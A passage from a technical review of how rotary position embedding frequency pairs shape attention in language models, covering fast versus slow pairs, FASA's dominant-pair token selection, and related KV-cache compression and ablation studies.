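Benchmark scores can show that 16 pairs select usable tokens, but not why a head would match content mainly in a few pairs, or which pairs to expect. The usual explanation is based on the geometry of RoPE. The distance to the fact a head has to find varies from one long text to the next. A slow pair gives a matching token nearly the same score at every distance, while a fast pair's score depends mostly on how far away the token is.

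### Averaging over unknown distances

Suppose a query matches a certain key, and the key's token is equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to N − 1. Within one pair, the norms and the content angle φ stay the same, so the average pair score is the product of the norms times the average cosine. That average has an exact form:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\Delta=0}^{N-1}\cos(\varphi+\Delta\theta)=\frac{\sin(N\theta/2)}{N\sin(\theta/2)}\,\cos\!\Big(\varphi+\frac{(N-1)\,\theta}{2}\Big)$$

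The content angle appears only in the last cosine, which is at most 1, so the largest average that any content angle can produce is the absolute value of the fraction in front of that cosine.

The fastest pair has θ = 1, so over a text of 4,096 tokens the denominator is 4,096 × 0.479, or about 1,964, and the average cosine can't exceed about 0.0005. With the norms of 2 and 3 from the earlier example, the pair's score swings between −6 and 6 but averages at most about 0.003. The slowest pair (at base 10,000) turns by only 27° over the whole text. With a content angle of zero, its cosine averages 0.96 and its score averages 5.8.

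The table gives the largest possible average cosine for several pairs. The last column uses the base of Llama 3 and a longer text:

| Pair | 4,096 tokens, base 10,000 | 32,768 tokens, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 48 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 63 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Although its average contribution is near zero, a fast pair raises the matching token's score at about half of all distances and lowers it at the other half, so it acts as noise. Wu and colleagues give exact bounds on this noise for any fixed query and key. Let U² be the sum of the squared norm products of the fast pairs. If these pairs turn often enough within the context, the variance of their combined score is close to U²/2.

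For example, suppose the slow pairs give the relevant token a lead of 6 over a rival whose score doesn't vary, and eight fast pairs each have a norm product of 2 for the relevant token. Then U² is 32, the variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4. If the noise is roughly normal, as Wu and colleagues assume, the relevant token falls behind its rival at about 7% of distances. If training shrinks the eight norm products to 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the relevant token almost never falls behind. Shortening the fast arrows therefore helps any head that must find content at unknown distances, so training may favor it.

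The argument depends on the distance being unknown. If the right token is always one place back, the content angle can cancel the rotation exactly, and a fast pair works very well. What counts as slow also depends on the range of distances. For tokens within the last 60 places, a pair that takes 628 tokens per turn rotates by at most 34°, so it is slow enough. (Borbely and colleagues' models, which ignore a pair once it has turned by 90°, follow the same logic.)

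### Where the division of labour comes from

The idea that fast and slow pairs do different jobs comes from *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, by Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues. They measured the average length of each pair's query and key arrows in Gemma 7B, using ten Shakespeare quotations. Slow pairs had the longest arrows in every layer, although the first and last layers also made some use of fast pairs. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. But an arrow's length only limits how much a pair can contribute to a score, so these measurements don't show what each pair does.

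In Gemma's first layer, two heads had unusually long arrows in their fast pairs. One always attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words are. Barbero and colleagues proved that RoPE makes this possible. If every token has the same key, and every query is that key rotated by one token's turn, the query and key line up exactly at a distance of 1. The fast pairs are out of line at all other distances, so lengthening their arrows can make the pattern as sharp as one likes. They also proved that a head without position encoding can't produce such a pattern.

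For slow pairs, they offered a conjecture and an indirect test. They suspected that Gemma uses these pairs as channels for meaning, in which case the rotation should be useless or even harmful. To check, they trained versions of a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch, with the rotation switched off in some of the pairs:

| Rotation | Perplexity, Wiki | Perplexity, FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
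| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The model performs just as well when the slowest quarter of pairs stops rotating, as the conjecture predicts. But it performs almost as well when the fastest quarter stops, so this is weak evidence that fast and slow pairs have different roles. The result also doesn't show that the slow pairs match content, only that they don't need to encode position.

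### Removing fast or slow dimensions

Chiang and Yogatama tested the idea more directly in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025). The controlled task mentioned earlier closely matches the assumptions of the averaging argument. An attention head learns 1,000 combinations of a query, a key and a value. In each trial it gets a random 128 of the keys and values, at positions up to 2,048, and must return the value that belongs to a given query. Position doesn't help it find the value. Training made the fast dimensions of the queries and keys small with RoPE but not without it, which helps explain why removing those dimensions did so little harm.

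They then examined three ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, whose heads all have 128 dimensions. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, in first, tenth or twentieth place. For every head, they trained a mask u, a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the entries of the query. The training minimised

$$\|\,\mathrm{output}(q)-\mathrm{output}(q\odot u)\,\|^2+\tfrac{1}{128}\sum_i u_i ,$$

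where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The second term pushes every number towards zero, and the first pushes back when this would change the head's output. On average, the slow dimensions kept higher values than the fast ones in all three models. Removing every dimension with a value below 0.5 hardly changed accuracy. It rose by 0.1 points in Llama and 0.9 in OLMo, and fell by 1.4 in Qwen.

Chiang and Yogatama point out a weakness of these masks. A dimension can have a large effect on a head's output without helping the model find the answer. They therefore also removed whole blocks of dimensions and measured accuracy. They did this only in retrieval heads, which they identified by how much attention weight the question and answer put on the instructions and documents. Accuracy in percent, averaged over the three places for the answer, was:

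| Model | Nothing removed | 16 fastest | 32 fastest | 16 slowest | 32 slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |

The 32 dimensions make up 16 pairs, the same number that FASA keeps. Removing the 16 fastest pairs lowered scores by at most 2.2 points, while removing the 16 slowest lowered them by between 20 and 58.

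In two of the models, the damage also depended on distance, as the geometry predicts. Without its 16 slowest dimensions, Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but rose from 48.6% to 52.0% when it was in the last one, just before the question. OLMo lost 17 points in the first case and one in the second. But Qwen's accuracy dropped to about 20% wherever the answer was, so the slow dimensions must do something in that model besides carrying content over long distances.

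The experiment is good evidence that these heads need their slow pairs and can do without their fastest ones. It doesn't show whether the slow pairs would be enough on their own, because Chiang and Yogatama never removed the 32 pairs in the middle. They also chose the blocks by speed, whereas FASA chooses pairs by their agreement with the head. In a block of 16 slow pairs, three might do all the matching, or all 16 might contribute equally. And because the experiment measured answers instead of top-K sets, we don't know which tokens the heads stopped selecting.

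### A replication with controls

It is also unclear which dimensions Chiang and Yogatama removed. Many models store the two coordinates of a pair 64 places apart, so the last 32 stored dimensions aren't the 16 slowest pairs. Chiang and Yogatama write that they assume an ordering by speed, but don't say how they applied it. Bayram worked out the ordering explicitly and got the same result in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026).

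Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in 4,096 tokens of text and removed dimensions from the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2. These are the shares of passphrases that the model recalled:

| Dimensions removed per head | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest dimensions did not harm recall, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. The second control weakens the earlier concern that slow pairs might matter because they maintain attention sinks. Other heads have sinks too, so if losing them were enough to ruin recall, recall should have fallen here as well. Sinks could still matter more in retrieval heads.

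The slow dimensions were important in all five models tested, but in at least one they affected more than retrieval. Removing 16 of them raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.9% in OLMo-2. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity by 10% and cut recall to 31%, which fits the general collapse that Chiang and Yogatama saw in that model.

Bayram also found that removing the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights had no effect on recall in OLMo-2. Although arrow length is a different measure, this result is a reason to be careful about treating long arrows in Gemma as a sign that a dimension is important for finding tokens.

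### Heads that look a fixed distance back

The averaging argument doesn't apply to heads that always attend to a token at the same distance. Their weights form a diagonal line in a plot of attention from each token to each earlier one, so researchers call this a slash pattern. *WavePrune* (2026) formally defines the pattern using an offset Δ and two small tolerances, ε and η. At least a fraction 1 − η of the tokens must put at least 1 − ε of their attention weight on the token exactly Δ places back.

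In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues explain how such heads arise. The queries all point in nearly the same direction, and so do the keys, so the content angle in each pair is almost independent of the words. If this angle is −Δθ for every pair, each with its own θ, all the cosines equal 1 at distance Δ. One token further back, the cosines of the slowest pairs have hardly changed, but that of the fastest pair has dropped to 0.54. Fast pairs can therefore pick out an exact distance, even one of thousands of tokens.

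*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* also removed the fast, medium or slow pairs from 16 heads in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with offsets between 503 and 3,827 tokens. Removing the fast pairs lowered the average attention score at the offset in every head, by 23% to 94%. Removing the slow pairs never lowered it by more than about 5%, and more than doubled it in two Llama heads. Removing the medium pairs lowered it in nine heads and raised it in seven. However, these patterns are faint, with average scores at the offset between 0.001 and 0.004. If these are softmax weights, the heads fall far short of *WavePrune*'s definition.

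These heads show that fast pairs can be useful at long range, which rules out a simple division where fast pairs handle nearby tokens and slow pairs handle distant ones. This doesn't contradict Chiang and Yogatama, who studied heads that find content at varying distances.

Slash patterns can also appear in heads dominated by slow pairs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Attention Patterns Exist* that a diagonal appears whenever both queries and keys change little from one token to the next. Moving one step along both the queries and the keys then leaves the score almost unchanged, however fast the pairs rotate. In one of their examples, a Qwen2.5 head has a clear diagonal even though its dominant pair takes more than two million tokens to complete a turn. When they moved the large values to a fast pair, the single diagonal became several parallel ones, spaced by that pair's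 period.

Slow pairs can also produce sinks. Yang and colleagues showed that if queries change slowly and one slow pair dominates the score, each key's score stays nearly the same from one query to the next. The head then keeps attending to the same few tokens, even if they are irrelevant to the current query. So slow rotation makes a pair suitable for matching content, but a slow pair may equally serve one of the functions that Wang and colleagues call structural.

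### Tasks that need one speed or both

Urrutia and colleagues tested the link between speed and function by training small models with one layer, one head and a single rotating pair, and varying the pair's speed. In one task, the model had to return the symbol at a given position in a list, and models with a slow pair failed. In another, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a symbol and return the number attached to it, which models with a fast pair failed to do. Only the rotation speed changed, so this is stronger evidence than the correlations found in Gemma 2.

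The results also suggest why positional heads in trained models use moderately fast pairs rather than the fastest ones. In the solution Urrutia and colleagues constructed for the position task, the pair can complete at most one turn over the length of the list. Otherwise, several positions have nearly the same angle, and the head can't distinguish them. For a list of 256 symbols at base 10,000, this excludes the 26 fastest pairs.

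Another task required both kinds of information. A symbol appeared at least twice, and the model had to return the number attached to its last occurrence. Models with a single rotation speed couldn't solve it, but models with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair could, as long as the rotating pair didn't turn too fast. A similar problem may arise in many real heads, for example when a variable in a program is reassigned and only its latest value matters.

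This matters less for FASA, because a selector that uses only content pairs would score both occurrences highly and would probably select both. The second stage then uses all the pairs, including those that distinguish the later occurrence from the earlier one. But an explanation of how the head itself works would be incomplete without the positional pairs.

### How slow is slow enough

Even the slowest pairs rotate, and *Round and Round We Go!* includes a proof that a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably put nearly all its weight on a target token if the text is long enough. The rotation angles come arbitrarily close to every direction, so a token at some other distance will line up with the query about as well as the target does. The length at which this happens depends on the base. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair completes more than two turns at base 10,000 but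 only a twentieth of a turn at base 500,000.

A larger base slows the pairs down, which makes neighbouring positions harder to distinguish. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that depends on how much of the score's norm belongs to fast pairs. As that share grows, a change in distance can reverse the order of two keys more often, but as it shrinks, the score changes less when a token moves by one place. They prove that, under certain conditions, a head can't avoid both problems at once beyond some context length for a given comparison between two keys. Their work builds on a 2026 proof by Du and colleagues that RoPE separates neither positions nor tokens well at long range.

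Wu and colleagues also estimated which problem was worse in 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversals. Retrieval tasks with several keys suffered mainly from poor discrimination between neighbouring positions, which is surprising if retrieval depends only on slow pairs. They then weakened the fast pairs, or stopped their rotation, in the half of the settings most prone to reversals, and strengthened the fast pairs in the rest. Accuracy improved in 63% of the settings for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since only half the settings had their fast pairs weakened or stopped, at least some of the gains must have come from strengthening them. But for each setting they reported the best of several strengths, chosen and measured on the same examples, so the improvements are probably overstated.

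### Are the dominant pairs the slow ones?

Wang and colleagues don't show that FASA's dominant pairs are slow. Their heatmaps order the pairs from fast to slow, so the position of the bright bands should indicate how fast the dominant pairs rotate, but they don't comment on where the bands fall or tabulate the dominant pairs by speed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that many dominant pairs are slow. Massive query and key values cluster in slow pairs, and *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* found that the pairs with the most influence on attention weights were moderately slow. But in a head with a slash pattern, the pairs that best match the full head's selection may well be fast, and calibration would also select them as dominant. Listing the speeds of the 16 chosen pairs in every head would be a simple test of the geometric explanation. If the explanation is right, the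 chosen pairs should be mostly slow in retrieval heads and faster in positional heads.

Even if that were true, it wouldn't explain why so few pairs have high agreement. Wang and colleagues give no proof of the sparsity they observe, and the ICLR area chair's remark about limited theoretical grounding still applies. At base 500,000, 22 of the 64 pairs don't complete a turn within 32,768 tokens. The averaging argument explains why content matching would favour slow pairs like these, but gives little reason to use only a few of them.

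Something in training must therefore concentrate the matching further. It may not be rotation, since Wang and colleagues also saw sparsity in a model without RoPE. A full theory would also have to explain why heads with the same set of rotation speeds end up with different dominant pairs.

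## Whether one fixed set of rotary pairs is the right subset

FASA reads the same 32 of the 128 numbers in every key. Other small summaries of the queries and keys might rank tokens just as well. If so, FASA's success would be weak evidence about rotary pairs. Other methods choose new dimensions for each query, look for better directions, replace the query with an average, or change the subset with distance. Models without RoPE also show whether a head needs rotation to become sparse at all.

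### Dimensions chosen for each query

Ribar and colleagues' SparQ estimates scores from the entries of the current query with the largest absolute values. The reasoning is that a query entry near zero adds almost nothing to a score, whatever the key contains.

But a large query entry doesn't help rank the keys if they all have the same value in that dimension. Take the query (3, 1) and the keys (2, 5) and (2, −5), whose full scores are 11 and 1. If SparQ could use only one dimension, it would take the first, which gives both keys a score of 6. The second dimension separates them, with scores of 5 and −5. FASA's calibration avoids this mistake because it compares each pair's ranking of the tokens with the head's, and a pair that scores every token alike can't match it.

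SparQ also picks single dimensions, which failed badly when Wang and colleagues tried it with a fixed set. Choosing again for each query removes part of the problem. A pair contributes

$$q_x k_x + q_y k_y ,$$

and if the rotated query arrow points 10° away from the x-axis, q_y is only 18% of q_x. The first product then usually makes up most of the pair score, and SparQ tends to select x. Later, when rotation has turned the arrow towards the y-axis, it tends to select y. A fixed set containing only x would lose most of the pair's information at that point. (At 45° the two entries are equal, so SparQ needs both.)

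Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on LongBench and report that SparQ's performance collapses with a budget of 256 tokens, which they attribute to its reliance on query size. Ribar and colleagues had reported that SparQ reduced data transfer by up to eight times without a substantial loss of accuracy, so it evidently works in some settings. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much worse SparQ's ranking is.

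Even a clear win for FASA would be evidence only against SparQ's rule, not against choosing dimensions separately for each query. The best choice for each query can't be worse than the best fixed set, because it could be that same set, but it is hard to find with little computation.

### Channels and directions fixed in advance

Double Sparsity, a 2024 method, is closer to FASA. It uses sample text to find the important channels (single dimensions) of each head, then selects tokens with those channels. *Post-Training Sparse Attention with Double Sparsity* reported minimal loss of accuracy when using one channel in sixteen. In a head with 128 dimensions, that is eight numbers per key, a quarter of what FASA reads.

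This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a pair is an "indivisible functional unit". One possible explanation is that good channels come from slow pairs. The slowest pairs barely turn, so a coordinate that points along their arrows can stay informative for the whole text. Calibration may matter too, because choosing dimensions by the size of the products could give a different set from choosing them by top-K agreement. Wang and colleagues give no figures for their failed attempt, so it isn't clear that every method using single dimensions must fail.

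Loki, also from 2024, allows any direction. It collects keys from sample text and finds their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. It then describes queries and keys by their coordinates along those directions and ranks tokens using only the first few. With all d directions u_i, the score would be unchanged:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (q\cdot u_i)(k\cdot u_i)$$

FASA restricts the directions to the original axes, taken in pairs, so the best 32 unrestricted directions are at least as good as the best 16 pairs by any measure. Loki may not find the best directions, because it chooses directions using only the keys. The trained directions in *Full Attention Strikes Back* have high recall, which suggests that mixing dimensions can help a lot, at least in retrieval heads.

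Loki's projection matrices need little extra memory, though Wang and colleagues object that the amount is significant. A full matrix for a set of keys has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as 64 tokens of cache, which is negligible in a long text. A better argument for pairs is that FASA can read them directly from the ordinary cache, without first converting keys and queries to new coordinates.

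A much cruder summary is the average key of a block of tokens, called a page. In their replies to the ICLR reviewers, Wang and colleagues used such averages to choose whole pages, once with all dimensions and once with only the dominant pairs, which make up a quarter of the dimensions. The dominant pairs ranked pages about as well as all the dimensions did. On five English question-answering tasks, they scored 0.4 to 1.8 points lower in five of six settings. On a Chinese task, DuReader, they scored 4 to 7 points higher.

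That result is less surprising than it looks, because averaging already nearly removes the fastest pairs. *VestigeKV* (Fan, 2026) applies the formula from the averaging argument to pages. If 32 neighbouring tokens have identical keys before rotation, the fastest pair's average arrow is only 2% as long as the original, while the slow pairs keep nearly their full length. A page average is therefore partly a summary of the slower pairs.

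### Ranking tokens without the current query

*TriAttention* (2026) uses all the pairs but ignores the current query. From sample text, it computes each head's average query before rotation. It then estimates how strongly future queries will attend to each cached key, as follows:

1. Treat the average query as if it were a real one.
2. Compute the key's score for that query at distances reaching 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 65,536 tokens into the future.
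3. Add a term based on the key's length, which counts for more in heads whose queries vary more.
4. Average the results over all these distances.

Every 128 tokens, the method deletes the lowest-scoring keys if the cache is over budget.

This can work because a head's queries often point in nearly the same direction before rotation. *TriAttention* measures this as the length of the average query divided by the average length of the queries. This ratio is 1 if the queries all point the same way and close to 0 if their directions cancel out. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of heads scored above 0.95, whether the text was mathematics, code or chat. For vectors of equal length in a plane, 0.95 corresponds to a typical spread of about 18° around the average direction.

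On AIME25, the 2025 problems of the competition used to test FASA, Qwen3-8B scored 32.9% with *TriAttention*, 20.0% with SnapKV at the same budget, and 40.8% with full attention. On MATH500, *TriAttention* scored 68.4% with only 1,024 tokens in the cache, compared with 69.6% for full attention. These results aren't comparable with FASA's, since the models differ and FASA never deletes a token, but they show that a good part of token selection doesn't depend on the current query.

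A small calculation shows which part. Ignore rotation for a moment and write the query as the head's average query c plus a deviation e, and each key as the average key κ plus a deviation f. The score is then

$$(c+e)\cdot(\kappa+f) = c\cdot\kappa + e\cdot\kappa + c\cdot f + e\cdot f .$$

The first two terms are the same for every key, so they don't affect the ranking. The term c·f favours the same keys for every query, and an average query captures it completely. Only e·f depends on both the particular query and the particular key. With rotation, the first two terms also depend on distance, but the same division still holds among tokens at the same distance.

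Even when queries are similar, e·f can matter. If the keys hardly differ along c, a small deviation in the query can decide which token ranks first. Similar queries are still a serious complication for FASA, because a pair can reach high contextual agreement through c·f alone. Testing a pair with a query from another prompt, as suggested earlier, would show how common this is.

### A subset that changes with distance

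HiSA, the method by Borbely and colleagues that drops a pair once it has turned by 90°, makes the subset depend on distance. Pair l works up to a distance of

$$\Delta_{\max,l} = \frac{\pi/2}{\theta_l},$$

and a token drops out of attention completely once the slowest pair has turned too far. The rule needs no calibration and never looks at the content. Their models have 32 pairs per head. At base 10,000, these are the numbers of pairs in the score at different distances:

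| Distance in tokens | Pairs used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 4 |
| over 11,800 | 0 |

The small model's lower loss, mentioned earlier, also held at a larger base and in a larger model. The results for texts of 4,096 tokens were:

| Parameters | Base | Share of dot product computed | Loss, full product | Loss, HiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 10,000 | 29.3% | 2.906 | 2.880 |
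| 135 million | 20,000 | 34.2% | 2.908 | 2.869 |
| 360 million | 10,000 | 29.3% | 2.587 | 2.575 |

The first difference amounts to 2.6% lower perplexity. It is probably not due to chance, since HiSA also had the lower loss with each of three random seeds at 2,048 tokens, averaging 3.024 against 3.052. The exact cutoff hardly matters, since limits of 45°, 90° and 180° gave losses within 0.012 of each other, and even a limit of a full turn beat the complete product.

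HiSA's lead may come partly from the small rotation base, though. At 2,048 tokens, the lead was 0.035 with a base of 10,000. When Borbely and colleagues raised the base to 500,000 but kept the old distance limits, the lead shrank to 0.009, about the size of the random differences between runs. It shrank mostly because the full product did better. Larger models with large bases might therefore do no better with HiSA than with the full product, but a tie would still mean that they can do without most of the product.

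Average loss is also a weak test of long-range selection. In Fan's experiment with a different model, keeping only recent tokens raised the average loss by 0.009 but raised the loss on a fact hidden earlier in the text by 15. HiSA did well on a more direct test, in which a model had to repeat 32 tokens it had seen 2,560 tokens earlier. HiSA repeated 77% of them correctly, compared with 60% for the full product. Only six of the 32 rotary pairs are active at that distance, so a few slow pairs can evidently find an exact passage, at least in a model trained to use them that way.

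### What ordinary models do with distant fast pairs

FASA works on models trained with all their rotary pairs, so the more relevant question is whether the parts that HiSA drops already have little effect in such models. Borbely and colleagues switched a trained 135-million-parameter model to HiSA without changing its weights. This removed 71% of the dot product but raised the loss only slightly, from 2.906 to 2.937. After further training on 1.35 billion tokens, the loss fell to 2.836, compared with 2.838 for a copy that continued training with the full product.

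They also measured each pair's influence at each range of distances by removing its contribution to the scores of all keys in that range and recording how much the attention output changed. They then repeated the calculation using the pair's score for an unrelated key, taken from the same position in another document. If the real score changes the output less than the unrelated one, the model has learned to suppress that pair at that distance.

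Before training, the two changes were about equal. The model soon learned to use pairs at small angles. After a billion tokens, only 2 to 5% of the measurements below 90° for the eight fastest pairs were still under the reference. Suppression at large angles developed much more slowly. Between 180° and 360°, the share under the reference rose from 33% after a billion tokens to 48% at the end of training. In SmolLM-135M, which has the same architecture but was trained on about 600 billion tokens, the share beyond 180° was 87 to 95%.

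The effect also shrank. After a billion tokens, the fast pairs had 4.6% as much influence beyond two full turns as they had below 45°, and by the end of training they had 2.1%. In SmolLM-135M the figure was 0.5%. The first layer was an exception in every model, with pair scores above the reference at all distances.

This is good evidence that ordinary training makes distant fast pairs mostly irrelevant, as the averaging argument predicts. A few heads could still use fast pairs to look a fixed distance back. Borbely and colleagues sum the effects over all heads in a layer, so such heads could be hard to see. They also tested only very small models.

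Two other methods from 2026 use wider limits. ATFlash, by Hayashi and colleagues, keeps each pair for two full turns by default and works on trained models without changing them. *WavePrune* keeps each pair for one full turn, both in trained models and in GPT-2 models trained with the limit. A model that hasn't adapted to the limit presumably needs a wider one. When Borbely and colleagues tried the one-turn limit in a model trained from scratch, it kept less than half of HiSA's gain.

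### Why a fixed set is a compromise

If the useful pairs change with distance, no fixed set can be ideal for every token. If HiSA's 90° limit is roughly right, a head with 64 pairs and base 500,000 has 54 useful pairs at a distance of 10 tokens, 32 at 1,000 tokens, and 15 at 32,000 tokens.

FASA's 16 pairs would then be about enough for distant tokens in a long text, provided that calibration picked the slow pairs, but they would leave out most of the useful information for nearby tokens. Adding fast pairs would improve the ranking of nearby tokens but add noise to the scores of distant ones. Calibration probably balances these effects differently in each head, depending on where that head's highest-scoring tokens usually are. This could be one reason why the selected pairs differ between heads with the same rotation speeds.

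The first stage might avoid much of the compromise by scoring the latest 256 tokens with all 64 pairs and earlier tokens with only the slow pairs. In a text of 32,000 tokens, it would then read only 2.4% more data. The two groups' scores might not be directly comparable, because they would come from different numbers of pairs, but the small loss when Borbely and colleagues switched a trained model to HiSA suggests this problem is manageable. Measuring how closely this mixed rule's selections match the full head's would show how many of FASA's errors come from using one set at every distance.

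### Sparsity without full rotation

The claim that sparsity comes from RoPE itself is easier to judge in models that rotate only part of each key, or none of it. Wang and colleagues first looked at DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses partial rotation. They computed agreement for the rotated pairs and the unrotated dimensions, and reported a clear pattern of sparsity that fits their hypothesis. FASA averaged 40.6 over six LongBench tasks with 256 tokens, against 41.1 with the full cache.

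That result would be more informative if it included how many of the best dimensions were rotated. If most were unrotated, the model would be matching content where RoPE has no effect, but if most were rotated, RoPE might still be important.

Baichuan-13B has no rotation at all. It uses ALiBi, which lowers every score in proportion to distance:

$$s = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} - m_h\,\Delta$$

Each head h has its own fixed slope m_h. Wang and colleagues found that in heads 19 to 31, a few dimensions had much higher agreement than the rest. In the other heads, nearly every dimension had an agreement of about 0.7, which they described in a reply to a reviewer as "extremely high contextual awareness across all dimensions".

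The slopes may explain this more simply. The standard ALiBi recipe for a model with 40 heads per layer, such as Baichuan-13B, gives the 13 smallest slopes to heads 19 to 31, counting from zero. Those slopes run from 1/32 down to 1/256, while the largest slope in the other heads is about 0.92. At a distance of 256 tokens, a slope of 0.92 lowers the score by 235, which will usually outweigh the dot product. A head with that slope selects mostly the latest tokens, and so does any single dimension once the same penalty is added to its score.

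Wang and colleagues don't say whether they included the penalty when they computed agreement. If they did, high agreement in every dimension is just recency bias, and the content of the queries and keys influences selection most in the 13 heads with weak penalties. Those heads turned out to be sparse, so the experiment would be better evidence for sparsity without rotation than Wang and colleagues' description suggests.

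The benchmark results for Baichuan-13B are less convincing. Wang and colleagues report no significant degradation, but FASA scored lower than the full cache on all six tasks, and the average fell from 18.5 to 17.1, a relative loss of 8%. The model is also too weak on these tasks to be a good test. With the full cache it scored 9.1 on Qasper, while the RoPE models in the LongBench comparison scored over 40.

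### A model that never rotates its keys

Fan studied Kimi Linear 48B, whose full-attention layers use no position encoding. For each token, each of these layers stores 512 numbers for content and 64 in a separate branch. DeepSeek designed this branch to carry RoPE, but Kimi Linear never rotates it. Those 64 numbers are 11% of the total but account for 67.6% of the variance in the attention scores. If the two parts vary independently, scores from the branch alone would have a correlation of 0.82 with the full scores.

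Fan's explanation is based on normalisation, not rotation speeds. The model normalises the content part, which removes most differences in vector length between tokens. Only the branch can still make one token's stored vector much longer than another's, so the model learns to use the branch to mark important tokens.

To test this, Fan hid facts in long texts and kept only one token in 32, chosen before the question arrived. The selection rule picks tokens whose branch differs sharply from the slowly changing average around them. With 8,192 tokens of text, the model retrieved the fact in 89% of trials. The same rule worked in only 8% of trials with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where RoPE does rotate the branch. Rotation is a plausible cause of the gap, but the two models differ in many other ways, and a rule using all 576 numbers also did worse in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (42%, compared with 86%).

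The 8% also doesn't contradict FASA's good scores on the same model, because Fan's rule has to select tokens without using the query, whereas FASA compares every key with the current query.

*VestigeKV* also has a second stage that does use the query, the closest parallel to FASA. For each token outside the kept set, this stage reads the 64 branch numbers, 64 coordinates that summarise the content, and one number for the summary's error. Together these are 22% of what the model stores, close to the quarter of each key that FASA reads. When the token with the highest score was outside the kept set, the second stage recovered it about 95% of the time. With both stages, the model retrieved the hidden fact in all 24 trials, even when the first stage kept only one token in 128.

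The branch doesn't seem to contain a much smaller subset of directions that works as well. When Fan reduced it to its 32 strongest directions, retrieval with the first stage alone fell from 88% to 75%, and with 16 it fell to 54%. Almost all of this evidence comes from one model. In a second model without position encoding, the selection rule still ranked above its alternatives, but the model couldn't be compressed as heavily.

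### What rotation contributes

Together, the results for Baichuan-13B and Kimi Linear make it very unlikely that a head needs RoPE to become sparse. Ordinary training can concentrate the scores in a few dimensions without rotation, and normalisation is one possible cause. The evidence on slow pairs shows that RoPE still strongly influences which dimensions the scores concentrate in.

RoPE also makes the pairs meaningful units. In a head without rotation, one can multiply every query by an invertible matrix A and every key by the inverse of its transpose, and all the scores stay the same:

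$$(Aq)\cdot(A^{-\top}k) = q\cdot k$$

Without RoPE, a change of coordinates that preserves the head's scores can spread one dimension's contribution across all dimensions or concentrate it in a few. Sparsity in single dimensions therefore depends partly on which coordinates training happened to produce. With RoPE, the pairs rotate at different speeds, so a change that preserves the scores at every distance can only rotate or rescale the two dimensions within each pair. This leaves every pair's score the same, so whether a few pairs dominate is a property of the head's scores and doesn't depend on the coordinates.

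A head without RoPE that shows no sparsity in its original dimensions might still be sparse in other directions. A fair test would therefore train two otherwise identical models, one with RoPE and one without, and find the smallest number of directions each needs to reach a given agreement with the full head's token selection. If the model with RoPE needed clearly fewer, rotation would be a cause of the sparsity.

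## What a dominant subset does and does not explain about a head

Interpretability researchers often want to know why a head attended to a particular token. They can't tell from the full-head score, which is a single number, whether the token scored highly because of its meaning, its grammatical role or its position. If a few frequency pairs determine which tokens a head selects, the reason should be easier to find.

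A dominant subset would let a researcher look for a match in 16 planes instead of 128 dimensions, or in a single plane for the rare head with one very strong pair. The researcher could then draw every query and key in that plane as an arrow and see which tokens have arrows pointing the same way.

The formula for a pair score also separates content from position, so we can calculate what the same token would have scored at any other distance. For example, if the two arrows have norms 2 and 3 and a content angle of 10°, and the pair has turned by 80°, the score is 6 × cos 90° = 0. At distance zero it would be 5.9, so the low score comes from the token's distance rather than its content. This works for any pair, dominant or not, but a few such calculations are much easier to interpret than 64.

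Contextual agreement might also be a quick test of whether a head selects by content. It isn't enough by itself, because a pair can agree with the head by matching its sinks and recent tokens. Urrutia and colleagues use a more direct test to tell positional heads from symbolic ones. They swap two blocks of a prompt and check whether the attention weight stays in place or moves with the text. This test also works for a single frequency, so one could require a contextual pair to pass it as well as agree with the head.

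### Are pairs meaningful units?

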